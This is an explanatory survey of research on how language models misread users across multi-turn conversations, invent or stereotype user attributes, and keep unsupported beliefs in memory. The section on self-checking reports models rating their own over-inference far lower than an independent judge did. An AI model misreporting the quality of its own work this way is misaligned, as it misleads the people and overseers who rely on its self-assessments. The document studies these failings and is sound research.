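An assistant that misreads a user early in a conversation can still be wrong at the end. An ideal learner recovers from a misleading first cue once it has enough later evidence, as it did in the flight-booking task. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) tested whether language models also recover. It used tasks with known right answers, such as arithmetic and programming, so it measured how models misread requests rather than preferences.

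### One task, whole or in pieces

In one of the problems, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. In the split version, the user begins with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" and adds the other facts one message at a time. An assistant that calculates an answer before the user mentions the melting will get three hours instead of the correct five.

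GPT-4o-mini plays the user. Each turn, it reveals at most one fact, choosing the one that best fits the conversation and rewording it. The assistant isn't told that more facts are coming. It can ask a question or attempt an answer, and the conversation ends when an attempt is right or the facts run out. This scoring is lenient because one correct attempt is enough, however many wrong ones came before it.

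Laban and Hayashi ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task. On average, a model's score fell by 39 per cent when the user gave the task one piece at a time. (A figure in the paper gives 35 per cent, but the table of results supports 39.) GPT-4.1's score dropped from 91.7 to 70.7 on arithmetic and from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries. When the user sent the same pieces together as a bulleted list, models kept 95 per cent of their original score, so rewording the task as pieces did little harm. In a smaller test, two models had the same problem when the task came in only two pieces.

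Translation was an exception. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did about as well when each message added two more sentences to translate as when they received the whole document at once. A new sentence rarely changes the translation of earlier ones, whereas learning that the snowballs melt changes the whole answer. Correcting a misreading of a user often requires similar revision. If Ruth mentions only in her third message that the vegetarian dinner is for a guest, the assistant has to reinterpret her first message.

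### Ability and reliability

Each model attempted each version of a task ten times, which let the researchers separate two ways of getting worse:

ability = 90th percentile of the ten scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Ability is roughly how well the model does in its best runs, and unreliability is the gap between its best and worst. Splitting the tasks reduced ability by 16 per cent but more than doubled unreliability. The gap between good and bad runs of the same task averaged 50 points.

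The split makes models look more capable than they would seem to a user, who usually has the conversation once. On the four of six tasks with right-or-wrong answers, a model needs only two correct runs in ten to get full marks for ability.

Reducing the randomness with which a model picks its words worked well for complete requests, but in split conversations a gap of around 30 points remained even at the lowest setting. A small difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

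### Answering too soon

Laban and Hayashi identify four behaviors behind the failures. Models propose complete answers too early, filling the gaps with assumptions. They then rely on those answers, and their later attempts become bloated. They give too much weight to the first and last turns and neglect the middle. They also write long replies, which introduce more assumptions that they can mistake for the user's requirements. Because the latest message also has a strong influence, first impressions don't necessarily prevail.

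The best evidence that the earlier conversation does harm comes from an experiment in which the user's final message repeated every fact.

| Model | All pieces in one message | One piece per turn | One piece per turn, then all repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 |
| GPT-4o | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 |

The final message contained everything in the one-message version, yet the models still scored 14 to 18 points lower. The preceding turns lowered their scores, which may have been because of the models' own wrong answers or just the extra text. This experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

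Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, give a different explanation. They argue that an early guess is reasonable, since training rewards models for being helpful and often penalizes evasive replies. When a model has little information, it assumes what a typical user would want. In their view, the damage comes later, when the user adds a detail without commenting on the guess and the model takes this as approval. The simulated users in the original experiment add details in this way, without commenting on the model's guesses.

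Their remedy is a second model, the mediator, which reads the conversation and writes out the user's full request. The assistant then answers the rewritten request. The mediator follows rules that another model wrote by comparing failed conversations with complete versions of the same requests, using five examples per task.

| Model | Complete request | In pieces | In pieces, rewritten by the mediator |
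|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

(For complete requests, the paper gives GPT-5.2 an average of 92.7, but its four task scores average 91.1.)

The mediator recovers about 60 per cent of the loss, but this doesn't settle which explanation is right. Rewriting the request also removes the assistant's earlier answers from view, and one of the published rules is to use only details from the user and ignore the AI's responses. The same fix would make sense if the problem were that models rely too much on their own answers. Liu and colleagues also argue that larger models can't solve the problem, because performance falls by about 60 per cent at every size, but that figure appears to be the share of performance that models kept. Their comparison with stored memory is more useful. Adding Mem0 to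 GPT-4o-mini raised its score only from 53.6 to 56.5, so having the facts available was not enough.

Do models simply trust their own words more than the user's? Pan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *User-Assistant Bias in LLMs*, tested this with conversations in which the user and the assistant give different values for the same symbol, such as a letter or an object's colour. Each side speaks last equally often. The model must then say what the value is, and its score is:

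bias = (answers matching the user − answers matching the assistant) / (all answers matching either)

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 scored close to 0.8, meaning they sided with the user about nine times in ten. Claude 4 and GPT-5 models showed little or no bias, and models trained to reason at length were close to neutral. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 still lost about 40 per cent of their performance on Laban and Hayashi's split tasks, so a general preference for their own statements can't explain the loss.

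The two results are consistent if what matters is whether the user contradicts the assistant outright. The user does so in the symbol test, but in the snowball problem the user only mentions melting, and the assistant has to notice that its earlier answer no longer holds. HorizonBench found a similar weakness when users mentioned a promotion without saying what it changed. This suggests that if an assistant wrongly assumes a user is vegetarian, "No, I eat meat" will work better than a passing mention of roast chicken.

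### Changes that the user proposes and then rejects

Newer models still have the problem. In September 2026, *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues) adapted 414 of the split tasks and scored only the final response. It also added two kinds of interruption. In one, the user asks two clarifying questions that change nothing. In the other, the user suggests a change, such as buying two bags instead of four, and then decides against it. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed correctly. The rows for individual models combine the published scores for the four kinds of task.

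| Model | One message | In pieces | With clarifying questions | With a rejected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 93.0 | 63.0 | 60.9 | 53.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95.4 | 61.1 | 54.1 | 58.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 95.7 | 55.8 | 55.3 | 53.6 |
| All eight models | 91.7 | 55.4 | 51.0 | 47.4 |

None of these three models is its maker's strongest, but each solves almost every task from a single message and loses at least 30 points when the same task is split across several messages. The loss is much smaller on programming tasks, where the three models scored between 88 and 95 per cent in split conversations, perhaps because recent training has concentrated on long coding sessions.

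Five of the eight models got either 45 or 46 of the 107 split database tasks right, even though they differ greatly in strength. This suggests that the way the test divides or marks those tasks limits the scores, so part of the overall loss may not come from the models.

Rejected changes lowered the eight models' accuracy by 8 points on average, even though the user ended up wanting exactly what they had wanted before. Accepted changes lowered it by 5.6 points, even though the revised tasks were about as easy as the originals when stated directly. In a longer test with four models, the user proposed and rejected up to four different changes. The first caused the largest drop on average, but accuracy generally kept falling, and after four changes it was 20.8 points below the uninterrupted conversation. Four rounds of clarification lowered accuracy by 8.1 points.

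Chen and colleagues looked at tasks that models got right without the interruption and wrong with it. After a rejected change, the rejected content appeared in 60 per cent of these wrong answers. After an accepted change, the old requirement appeared in 31 per cent. The models seem to treat whatever a user has mentioned as something the user wants. Even without a long conversation, adding a rejected proposal to a single complete message reduced accuracy by 7.5 points. Four rounds of neutral clarification after a rejection lowered accuracy by another 2.7 points.

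The same confusion would be a problem for a system that builds user profiles. If Ruth says she might give up meat and later says she won't, a careless summary might record the idea but leave out her decision. The benchmark doesn't test this because its requirements concern quantities and function names.

Training can reduce the problem. In one method, a copy of each model read only the conversation and was trained to match the predictions of a frozen copy that had read the complete, current version of the task. This raised accuracy by 10.8 points on average across four small models. After a rejected change, accuracy rose from 31.5 to 38.6 per cent, still far below the models' accuracy with a complete request.

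### Finding the misread turn

An assistant that detects a misunderstanding could start again, but it would then lose what it had understood correctly. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) describes a method called Loci that tries to find the faulty reading and repair only that. In the paper's example, a user asks for a flight "not before 6 p.m." and the assistant records the opposite. Every later suggestion will then be wrong, however well the assistant handles the rest of the conversation.

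Loci starts with a full list of things the user might want and, for each one, identifies which of the assistant's conclusions would be wrong if the user wanted it. Suppose Ruth asks for a dinner idea, and the assistant has concluded that she wants no meat, no nuts and nothing that takes over half an hour. She rejects its suggestion of a mushroom omelette, which leaves four possible dishes. Loci gives these dishes equal weights, then multiplies each dish's weight by 0.9 for every conclusion it fits and by 0.1 for every conclusion it conflicts with.

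| Dish | Conflicts with | Weight | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken stir-fry | No meat | 0.081 | 32% |
| Turkey wraps | No meat | 0.081 | 32% |
| Bean casserole | Half an hour | 0.081 | 32% |
| Lamb stew | No meat, half an hour | 0.009 | 4% |

The probability that a reading is wrong is the combined share of the dishes it rules out:

c(i) = Σ b(x), over every x that reading i rules out

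Here b(x) is a dish's share of the total. For "no meat" this comes to 68 per cent, for "half an hour" 36 per cent, and for "no nuts" zero. These add up to more than 100 per cent because two readings can be wrong at once. Loci can recover because, unlike the ideal learner in the flight task, it never treats a reading as certain.

If the highest of these probabilities is low, the assistant carries on. If it is moderate, the assistant asks the user, in this case whether Ruth wants a meatless dish. If it is high, the assistant drops the reading without asking.

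Morosini and colleagues tested Loci on a game of twenty questions in which Llama 3.1 8B played both the assistant and the user, and misreadings arose naturally. After a first wrong guess, Loci needed 8.1 more exchanges on average to reach the right answer. The best alternative, which checked the most recent reading first, needed 20.2, and starting again needed 41.8. Across the four categories of object, Loci needed 46 to 79 per cent fewer exchanges than the best alternative in each.

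They also asked Llama to pick out its own mistakes. When both methods checked every suspect reading, Loci needed 41 per cent fewer exchanges than Llama's own diagnosis. The researchers suggest that whatever led Llama to misread an answer also affects its search for the error. An assistant that reviews its own notes about a user might have the same difficulty.

Laban and Hayashi advise users to start a new conversation when the current one goes wrong. They have in mind a user who can put everything into one message, so their advice need not conflict with the poor result for restarting here. In twenty questions, a restart makes the user answer all the questions again. On a set of travel and restaurant dialogues, where the assistant could recover a lost detail with one targeted question, restarting took 3.2 exchanges and Loci took 2.6.

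Mistakes in a conversation about someone's tastes would be much harder to repair. Loci needs a finite list that contains the right answer, a user whose wishes don't change, and a clear signal of failure. Conversation seldom supplies such a list, as with the shopping task. Ruth may also reject a dish because she has changed her mind since her first message. Loci would then search for a misreading that never happened.

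### Reading a model's guess about the user

A model can also form an early impression of who the user is, which may never appear in its replies. Researchers look for such impressions with linear probes, the simplest form of the probes used on the flight-booking models. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, 5,120 of them in the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

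p = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

The x values are the model's numbers, the w values are the weights, and σ is a function that turns any total into a number between 0 and 1. Researchers set the weights using examples with known answers, then apply the probe to new conversations.

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, used probes to track what three small models inferred about a user's age, gender, race and socio-economic status. A simulated user introduced themselves, with or without stating one of these attributes, and then asked for advice about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits over six rounds. The researchers took readings at the introduction and after rounds one, three and six. Each time, they temporarily added the words "I think the gender of this user is", or the equivalent for another attribute, and examined the model's activity at that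 point.

Some conversations contained only neutral topics, such as bread or watching films, while others contained topics that earlier research links to stereotypes of a group, such as miso soup for Asian people. When the user had said nothing about race, the probe on Gemma 2 9B classified the user as Asian in 98.8 per cent of conversations with stereotypes of Asian people and in 7.4 per cent of neutral ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share classified as Asian rose from zero to 24.6 per cent by the end of the conversation.

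Users could rarely have found and corrected these assumptions by asking the models directly. When asked questions such as "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group at most 2 per cent of the time. The assumptions could still influence other answers. After a conversation with stereotypically Asian topics, a request for a story about a festival from "my culture" led Llama to write about Korean street food and K-pop.

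Stating the attribute at the start helped, but not reliably. With neutral topics, Llama's probes identified the stated group more than 90 per cent of the time throughout, while accuracy for OLMo 2 7B on age fell to 67 per cent by the end. When the later topics fitted stereotypes of a different group, Llama's probes gave the wrong gender in up to 38.6 per cent of cases. Gemma's probes did worse, and for several groups, including users who had said they were white or non-binary, they picked the stereotyped group more often than the stated one.

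In these models, weak later cues sometimes outweighed a user's plain early statement, whereas the usual worry is that first impressions persist. But the user's statement always came first, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would drop an early wrong guess when the user corrected it. A researcher could test this by putting the six rounds of stereotyped topics first and the statement last, then comparing the probe readings before and after the statement.

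Neplenbroek and colleagues also tried to change the guesses by adding the probe's weights to the model's activity. This was highly effective when they pushed towards the group the user had stated, but not when they pushed towards "no information". Afterwards, in the "no information" case, the models mentioned the stereotyped group even more often when answering indirect questions.

### The word-count objection

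A probe may be accurate only because the conversation's wording reveals the user's attributes, so its accuracy doesn't prove that the model has formed a view of the user. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, raised this objection to *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which trained probes on Llama 2 to identify a user's age, gender, education and socio-economic status with 94 to 98 per cent accuracy. Garg trained a simple classifier on the same conversations using only counts of short sequences in the text. It reached 92 to 98 per cent accuracy, and every published probe score fell within its margin of error.

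The likely reason is that language models wrote the conversations, with instructions to make the user's attribute show. Such a user will mention retirement or homework often enough for a word counter to do well. Garg concludes that these accuracies neither establish nor rule out an internal picture of the user.

The objection applies less to Neplenbroek and colleagues, whose probes were trained only on introductions. A word counter trained on people stating their race would not have learned to associate miso soup with any race. But their method has another weakness. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, trained similar probes on explicit statements about the user and tested them on ordinary conversations. They scored the probes on how well they matched the model's own view of the user, as given by its answers to multiple-choice questions.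 On a scale where 1 is perfect, the probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 on explicit statements but only 0.39 to 0.43 on ordinary conversations. Probes trained on ordinary conversations scored about 0.7 on such conversations. Probes trained only on statements such as "I am a woman" may therefore miss much of what a model infers from ordinary conversation.

Two other results from the dashboard study don't depend on how well its probes did on the written conversations. In the first, the researchers changed the model's activity and checked how its answers changed. When they set the user's socio-economic status to low, the chatbot said that no direct flights to Hawaii were available, though it had offered some before. When they used a second set of probes designed for control, a model judge could tell from the answers which way they had pushed the activity in 93 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the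 attribute. Word counts can't explain this result, which shows that answers respond to these patterns of activity. It doesn't show that the model settles on a view of each user and keeps it.

The second result comes from 19 real people who talked to the chatbot while a dashboard displayed its apparent guesses about them. Accuracy improved as the conversations went on, and after six turns the guesses about age, gender and education were right 78 per cent of the time on average. Guessing "adult, college-educated, female" for everyone would have scored higher, about 86 per cent, because all 19 participants were adults with degrees and 11 were women. Some of the improvement may have come from the display starting at "unknown" for every attribute.

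The dashboard was more convincing as a way to correct mistakes. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses when he asked what to wear to a party, and the dashboard showed him that this was because the system had classified him as a woman. Participants could correct a wrong guess by clicking the right value and having the chatbot answer again. Several preferred this to describing themselves in writing, although one woman found that she got better answers with her gender set to male.

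## MirageBench: attributes the user never mentioned

*The Personalization Mirage* introduced MirageBench in August 2026. The benchmark counts the guesses about a user that appear in a model's replies, whereas probes look for guesses the model may never state. Each model gets three facts about a person and then has to write something personal for them, which gives it many chances to infer more than the facts support.

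### Three remarks and six requests

MirageBench has 150 invented people, each with a profile of 15 attributes such as job, diet, hobbies and living situation. Fifty fit common stereotypes, fifty defy them and fifty do neither. The model receives only three remarks from each person. Alex Chen, for example, mentions being a software engineer at a Seattle startup, going rock climbing last weekend and loving it, and having a cat that knocked over a cup of coffee this morning. The model then writes Alex a dating profile, plans a weekend in an unfamiliar city, writes a letter of recommendation, chooses a $100 birthday gift, and describes Alex's home and main source of stress.

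A model judge, Claude Opus 4.7, lists every claim each reply makes about the user and sorts the claims into four categories. Three of the claims below come from the paper, and the one about living near Seattle is an added example.

| Claim about Alex | Category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoys rock climbing | Grounded | Alex said so |
| Lives in or near Seattle | Reasonable | It takes one common-sense step from working there |
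| Has a modern, functional apartment | Stereotyped | It fits an idea of software engineers, not anything Alex said |
| Wants to meet someone who shares a passion for adventure | Fabricated | Alex said nothing about relationships |

The last two categories count as over-inference:

over-inference rate = (stereotyped claims + fabricated claims) / all claims

The judge also sees the full profile, but uses it only to mark whether a claim is accurate. It categorizes the claim using only the three remarks, so saying that Alex has a modern apartment counts as over-inference even if it is true, because the remarks don't support it.

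To check the judge, one person labelled 400 claims without seeing its verdicts. The two agreed on whether a claim was over-inference in 95 per cent of cases, and the person was stricter in 14 of the 20 disagreements. Both had a loose standard for what is reasonable, though. The paper's example of a reasonable claim is that someone who watched anime until 4 a.m. "might be a night owl". One late night is weak evidence of a habit, and it would fall far short of the thresholds in PersonaMem-v3.

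### The request matters more than the model

All 12 models over-inferred user attributes, at rates from 35.1 per cent (Gemini 3.1 Pro) to 48.7 per cent (Qwen3-8B). GPT-5.5's rate was 38.5 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 had the second-lowest rate, 35.4 per cent, but the judge was also a Claude model, and the researchers did not repeat the scoring with a different judge. MirageBench did not test any of the leading models of late 2026.

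The rates varied much more between requests. The table gives the percentage of claims in each category, across all the models.

| Request | Over-inference | Fabricated | Stereotyped | Reasonable | Grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe my home | 57.8 | 38.0 | 19.8 | 27.2 | 15.0 |
| Letter of recommendation | 48.2 | 40.4 | 7.8 | 39.8 | 12.0 |
| What stresses me | 39.8 | 30.7 | 9.1 | 38.2 | 22.0 |
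| Weekend itinerary | 38.7 | 28.5 | 10.2 | 35.3 | 26.0 |
| Dating profile | 28.5 | 24.0 | 4.5 | 37.5 | 34.0 |
| Birthday gift | 27.0 | 18.3 | 8.8 | 32.9 | 40.0 |

Even the best model over-inferred more when describing a home (52.5 per cent) than the worst model did when choosing a gift (34.2 per cent).

Models over-inferred less about people who defied stereotypes (37.0 per cent) than about those who fitted them (44.8 per cent). Remarks like those of one male kindergarten teacher, who knits and has just lifted 500 pounds, probably leave a model less sure which stereotype to apply. This result is compatible with PersonaMem-v2, where models did worst on preferences that went against a stereotype, because that benchmark scored whether inferences were accurate and MirageBench scores whether the user's remarks support them.

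### Does inventing a home show a false belief?

The prompt "Describe what you think my apartment/home looks like" asks for a guess, and a model that answers with warm lighting, comfortable seating and a few plants has given one. A friend who had never visited might do the same without believing any of it. The question about stress also asks what the model thinks, and the request for a letter ends with "Make it convincing". In the letters, fabricated claims outnumbered stereotyped ones by five to one. Many were stock achievements such as mentoring junior colleagues, which the researchers attribute to the conventions of such letters.

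The scoring rule adds to the problem, because it counts a claim as over-inference even when the request requires it. Someone who asks for a weekend itinerary is presumably thinking of a trip, but the judge and the human annotator both labelled "The user is planning a weekend trip" as fabricated because none of the user's three remarks mentioned travel. The researchers accept that the rates for such requests are therefore upper bounds.

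The models were far more careful when the researchers asked them directly what they could infer from the three remarks. Between 0.7 and 4.6 per cent of those inferences were incorrect, which suggests that models can often distinguish evidence from embellishment when that is the task. The comparison with the main results is loose, because an unsupported inference may still be correct and because the researchers asked only for claims the model could "reasonably infer".

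A model's description of a home it hasn't seen is therefore poor evidence that it holds a false belief about the owner. The gift request provides better evidence, because a model can answer it without inventing anything. For example, it can suggest a chalk bag knowing only that the person climbs. Yet more than a quarter of the claims in the gift replies went beyond the user's remarks.

If a memory system stores a detail the model invented, the model will treat it as information about the user in later conversations, so what it "believed" when it wrote the reply matters less. In HaluMem, Chen and colleagues had the assistant mention false details that the simulated user neither confirmed nor denied. The five memory systems with reported results on this measure ignored between 45 and 81 per cent of these details and stored the rest. In the million-token histories, MemOS ignored only 29 per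 cent. Mem0 ignored 88 per cent, but it also stored just 3 per cent of what it should have.

*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) describes a case in which an assistant recommends audiobooks read by their authors over versions read by celebrities. The user replies by asking when their passport expires. LangMem, a memory system, still stores the recommendation as the user's preference.

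Models also make too much of what users do say. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested five models by having them write notes after a short chat about a mundane topic, such as organizing a garage, in which the user made a passing remark related to anxiety, numbers or forms. Depending on the model, the subject of the remark appeared in 78 to 100 per cent of the notes, compared with at most 5 per cent when the user hadn't made the remark.

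### Eight rounds of note-taking

In a small pilot, MirageBench tested what happens when a model keeps its own notes on a user. Each model started from three facts, received a new message from the user in each of eight rounds, and updated a profile with sections for observations, preferences, personality, demographics and predictions. The table shows eight of the 12 models, starting with the five whose profiles grew fastest.

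| Model | Inferred attributes, round 1 | Inferred attributes, round 8 | Removed per round (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 18.5 | 125.0 | 0.4 |
| GLM-5.1 | 16.5 | 121.5 | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.5 | 104.5 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 19.0 | 102.5 | 5.0 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 13.0 | 82.0 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.0 | 50.5 | 16.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.5 | 27.0 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 14.5 | 15.0 | 81.6 |

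If every entry were equally likely to be dropped, an attribute that GPT-5.5 inferred in round 1 would have a 97 per cent chance of remaining in the profile at round 8 (0.996⁷). With Qwen3.6-plus the chance would be 70 per cent. GPT-5.4-nano has by far the highest revision rate in the table, but it was probably discarding good entries along with bad ones, since four-fifths of a profile is unlikely to become wrong between one message and the next.

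The researchers found no case in which a model withdrew an inference because a later message contradicted it. The removals they examined looked like rewording or reorganization. In one example, GPT-5.5 inferred an "urban professional lifestyle" in round 2 and kept it after the user described visiting a big city "for the first time for fun" in round 7.

The pilot is seriously limited because it used only two invented people and the models had instructions not to remove earlier entries "unless the new message directly contradicts them". The city visit doesn't meet that standard, because the user might have been to other cities for work. It is more like the cyclist's broken leg in STALE, which Chao and colleagues call an implicit conflict. GPT-5.5 may therefore have been following its instructions. Every model had the same instructions, so the differences between models are more informative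 than the growth itself.

A profile of 125 attributes contains fewer than 125 mistakes, because the users revealed new things in every round and one section of the profile invited predictions. The researchers counted the entries without checking which were true, so the removal rates don't measure either rate in the two-rate model of error and correction.

Kim, Shah and Wang (2026), in *Not Yet in the Profile*, trained a small model to keep profiles of real people, using records such as their book ratings. Unlike the system in the MirageBench pilot, it mostly revised existing text. Over 1,000 updates to book readers' profiles, it made 1,122 edits, 153 additions and only 5 deletions. The profiles were limited to 128 tokens, so the model had to rewrite what they already contained. The growth in the MirageBench pilot may be due as much to unlimited space as to any tendency to avoid revision.

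### Self-checking

One possible safeguard is to have a model review its claims before storing them. After each MirageBench reply, the model sorted its own claims into the same four categories. Qwen3-8B classed 13.0 per cent of its claims as over-inference, the lowest share of any model, but the judge classed 48.7 per cent that way, the highest share. Kimi-K2.5 classed the most of its own claims as over-inference, 58.2 per cent, while the judge classed 43.1 per cent that way.

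Across the 12 models, the rank correlation between self-reported and measured rates of over-inference was −0.60, where −1 would mean exactly reversed rankings. Models with lower self-reported rates tended to over-infer more. But with so few models, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.90 to +0.06, and its upper end rises to +0.14 after allowing for models from the same family, so the true correlation may not be negative. Even so, a strong positive correlation looks unlikely, and a buyer would need one to choose a model by its self-reported rate.

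The most likely explanation is that some models label their own claims more strictly than others. They also differ in how they split their replies into claims. GPT-5.5 found an average of 34 claims per reply, while the judge found 12.

Self-checking works better for comparing replies from a single model. If we took one reply from the half in which the judge found more over-inference and one from the other half, the model's own audit would give the first reply the higher over-inference rate between 58 per cent of the time (Qwen3-8B) and 83 per cent of the time (Qwen3.6-plus), compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Eight of the 12 models reached at least 75 per cent. A system could use such an audit to choose which of a model's claims to check more closely, with a separate threshold for each model. But the test ranked whole replies rather than single claims. Some of the success may also reflect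 differences between tasks, since a model could beat guessing just by recognizing that describing an unseen home takes more guesswork than choosing a gift.

Even within one model, higher stated confidence may not mean an answer is more likely to be right. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models judged the ages of writers from their prose. For five of them, confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or higher on wrong answers.

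### Storing the evidence with the belief

*The Personalization Mirage* recommends marking every stored entry as stated by the user, inferred from linked evidence, or generated without evidence, but doesn't test the idea. Alex's job would be marked as stated, the home near Seattle as inferred from the remark about work, and the modern apartment, if stored at all, as generated without evidence. When Alex later asked for help choosing furniture, the assistant could ignore the apartment entry or ask about it. If Alex mentioned a long train ride in from Tacoma, the assistant could follow the link to the remark behind the Seattle inference and see how weak that evidence was.

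*When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) includes a detailed instruction of this kind for the model that writes the notes. The model must distinguish between what the user said, what the assistant suggested, what a third party reported and what remains uncertain. It may record a suggestion as a preference only if the user endorsed it. A system that followed this rule would not have stored the audiobook recommendation as the user's choice. *Eywa* (2026), a memory system, also keeps the original messages unchanged and revises only the beliefs linked to them.

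Labels depend on the model judging its evidence correctly, which Qwen3-8B did badly. Kim and colleagues' system can instead postpone the judgement by keeping unconfirmed interpretations in a buffer that the prediction model never reads. For example, if a fantasy fan gives a fantasy drawing guide three stars out of five, they may be tiring of fantasy or may just dislike drawing guides, so the system can wait for more ratings.

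Real readers' behaviour gives some support for waiting. After a low rating in a genre they usually rated highly, readers gave that genre at least four stars again within their next ten ratings 64 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent after a high rating. In predictions after these unusual ratings, the system's average error was slightly smaller with the buffer (0.69 stars) than without it (0.72). However, 79 per cent of the buffered interpretations of book ratings were still unresolved at the end.

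The fullest version of an evidence record dates from November 2026. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HabitusMem*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model, the writer, to prepare notes for a second model that answers the user or acts for them. The writer reads the original messages together with the user's new request. It then writes one line for each relevant belief, with four parts:

- the claim itself
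- the evidence, usually as message numbers
- the scope, such as "always" or "this delivery only"
- the status: active, superseded by a later preference, or retracted because the user asked the assistant to stop using it

The second model receives only these lines and the request. In one test, a user who forgot to buy dog food asks the assistant to order some, without naming a brand, flavour, size or address. The notes give the brand to always buy, the one-kilogram size and the home address. They list chicken as the flavour for the current stock and beef as the next one to try. Only beef is available, so the assistant orders it in all four runs.

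HabitusMem rewrites its notes from the original messages whenever the history or the request changes, much as Wang and colleagues recommend, so a mistake in one set of notes doesn't carry over to the next. But the note writer can read only part of a long history. In the question-answering test it read the beginning, so it could miss a correction the user made near the end.

Lu and colleagues tested the system on multiple-choice questions from PersonaMem-v2 and on VitaBench 2.0, where an assistant uses tools to order deliveries, arrange purchases and book travel. The table gives the percentage of PersonaMem-v2 questions answered correctly and the average VitaBench 2.0 task score out of 100, with two models reading the notes.

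| What the second model received | Questions, Qwen3.5 | Questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Tasks, Qwen3.5 | Tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 44.6 | 26.6 | 9.0 | 8.3 |
| Best rival memory system | 48.9 | 43.8 | 31.4 | 31.7 |
| HabitusMem notes | 53.7 | 48.4 | 32.9 | 35.7 |
| Full history | 56.9 | 52.7 | 33.8 | 31.2 |

HabitusMem beat the other memory systems in every column, but the full history was still better for multiple-choice questions. When the models had to write their own answers, HabitusMem scored 0.33 with Qwen and 0.38 with DeepSeek, against 0.23 and 0.30 for the full history. Its notes were also about 60 times shorter. With either model, the assistant succeeded in all four runs on only about 13 per cent of the tasks.

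Most of the gain on questions came from training the writer to select beliefs for the request. When the researchers hid the request from the writer, accuracy fell to about 40 per cent with Qwen and 34 per cent with DeepSeek. The evidence, scope and status fields contributed much less, adding 1.3 and 1.9 percentage points over a writer trained to produce the same claims as plain bullet points.

None of these tests measures over-inference, and the way Lu and colleagues trained the writer is somewhat concerning. They checked the format of its training examples but not whether the claims were true. In many examples, they also inserted the correct preference and filled in the evidence field with "user statement", although users in PersonaMem-v2 often only imply what they like. The evidence field should distinguish what users said from what the writer inferred, but a writer trained this way could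 learn to label its own inferences as user statements.

Even an accurate record may not change a model's answers. In a set of constructed examples, the writer correctly recorded all ten preferences that users had asked the assistant to forget, but Qwen followed only one of these requests in its answers and DeepSeek followed two. Both answered nine out of ten correctly when a preference had been superseded instead. Lu and colleagues point out that if the notes leave out retracted preferences, the model can't recognize which topics to avoid. That matters in a multiple-choice test, where the wrong options mention those topics. In an ordinary conversation, an assistant that had never read about a user's love of modernist architecture would have much less reason to mention it.

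## How stored beliefs about a user affect unrelated answers

A stored note about a user can change answers on unrelated subjects. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked this effect over 100 turns of conversation in *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*. The notes recorded a user's prejudices about other people, and the researchers measured bias in decisions about job applicants, borrowers and colleagues. The study is therefore only indirect evidence about misread preferences.

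### Prejudice that builds up in memory

Ma and colleagues tested six models, each with three memory systems (Mem0, LangMem and Letta). A simulated user asks questions from a standard academic test. In up to 30 per cent of turns, another model puts the question inside an anecdote that disparages a social group. In one kind, an older colleague fails at a task because of being "stuck in old ways" and a younger one solves it easily. The assistant answers the question, and the memory system stores the exchange.

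Every 20 turns, the researchers paused the conversation and tested the assistant on 3,776 decision scenarios in nine domains: race, gender, income, age, nationality, religion, sexual orientation, disability and appearance. Versions of a scenario differ only in the group the person belongs to. The assistant could consult its memory but not add to it, and gave each person a score from 0 to 100, such as a salary percentile. Bias in a domain is the spread of the groups' average scores:

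bias = √[(1/K) × Σ (average for group k − average across groups)²]

K is the number of groups, and the bias is zero if every group gets the same average score. Before the conversations began, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave average efficiency scores of 59.9 to 62-year-olds, 71.8 to 35-year-olds and 80.8 to 23-year-olds, a bias of 8.5. Its published starting bias scores average about 7.2 across the nine domains, so the model was already biased.

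When 30 per cent of the questions contained anecdotes, DeepSeek's bias had grown by 5.65 points by turn 80 with Mem0, but by only 1.72 with Letta. Claude 3 Haiku's bias grew by between 0.23 points with Letta and 2.43 with LangMem. Ma and colleagues conclude that closed models resist drift better than open ones, but with LangMem, Claude drifted slightly more than DeepSeek. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, also drifted little, perhaps because it picks up less from its context.

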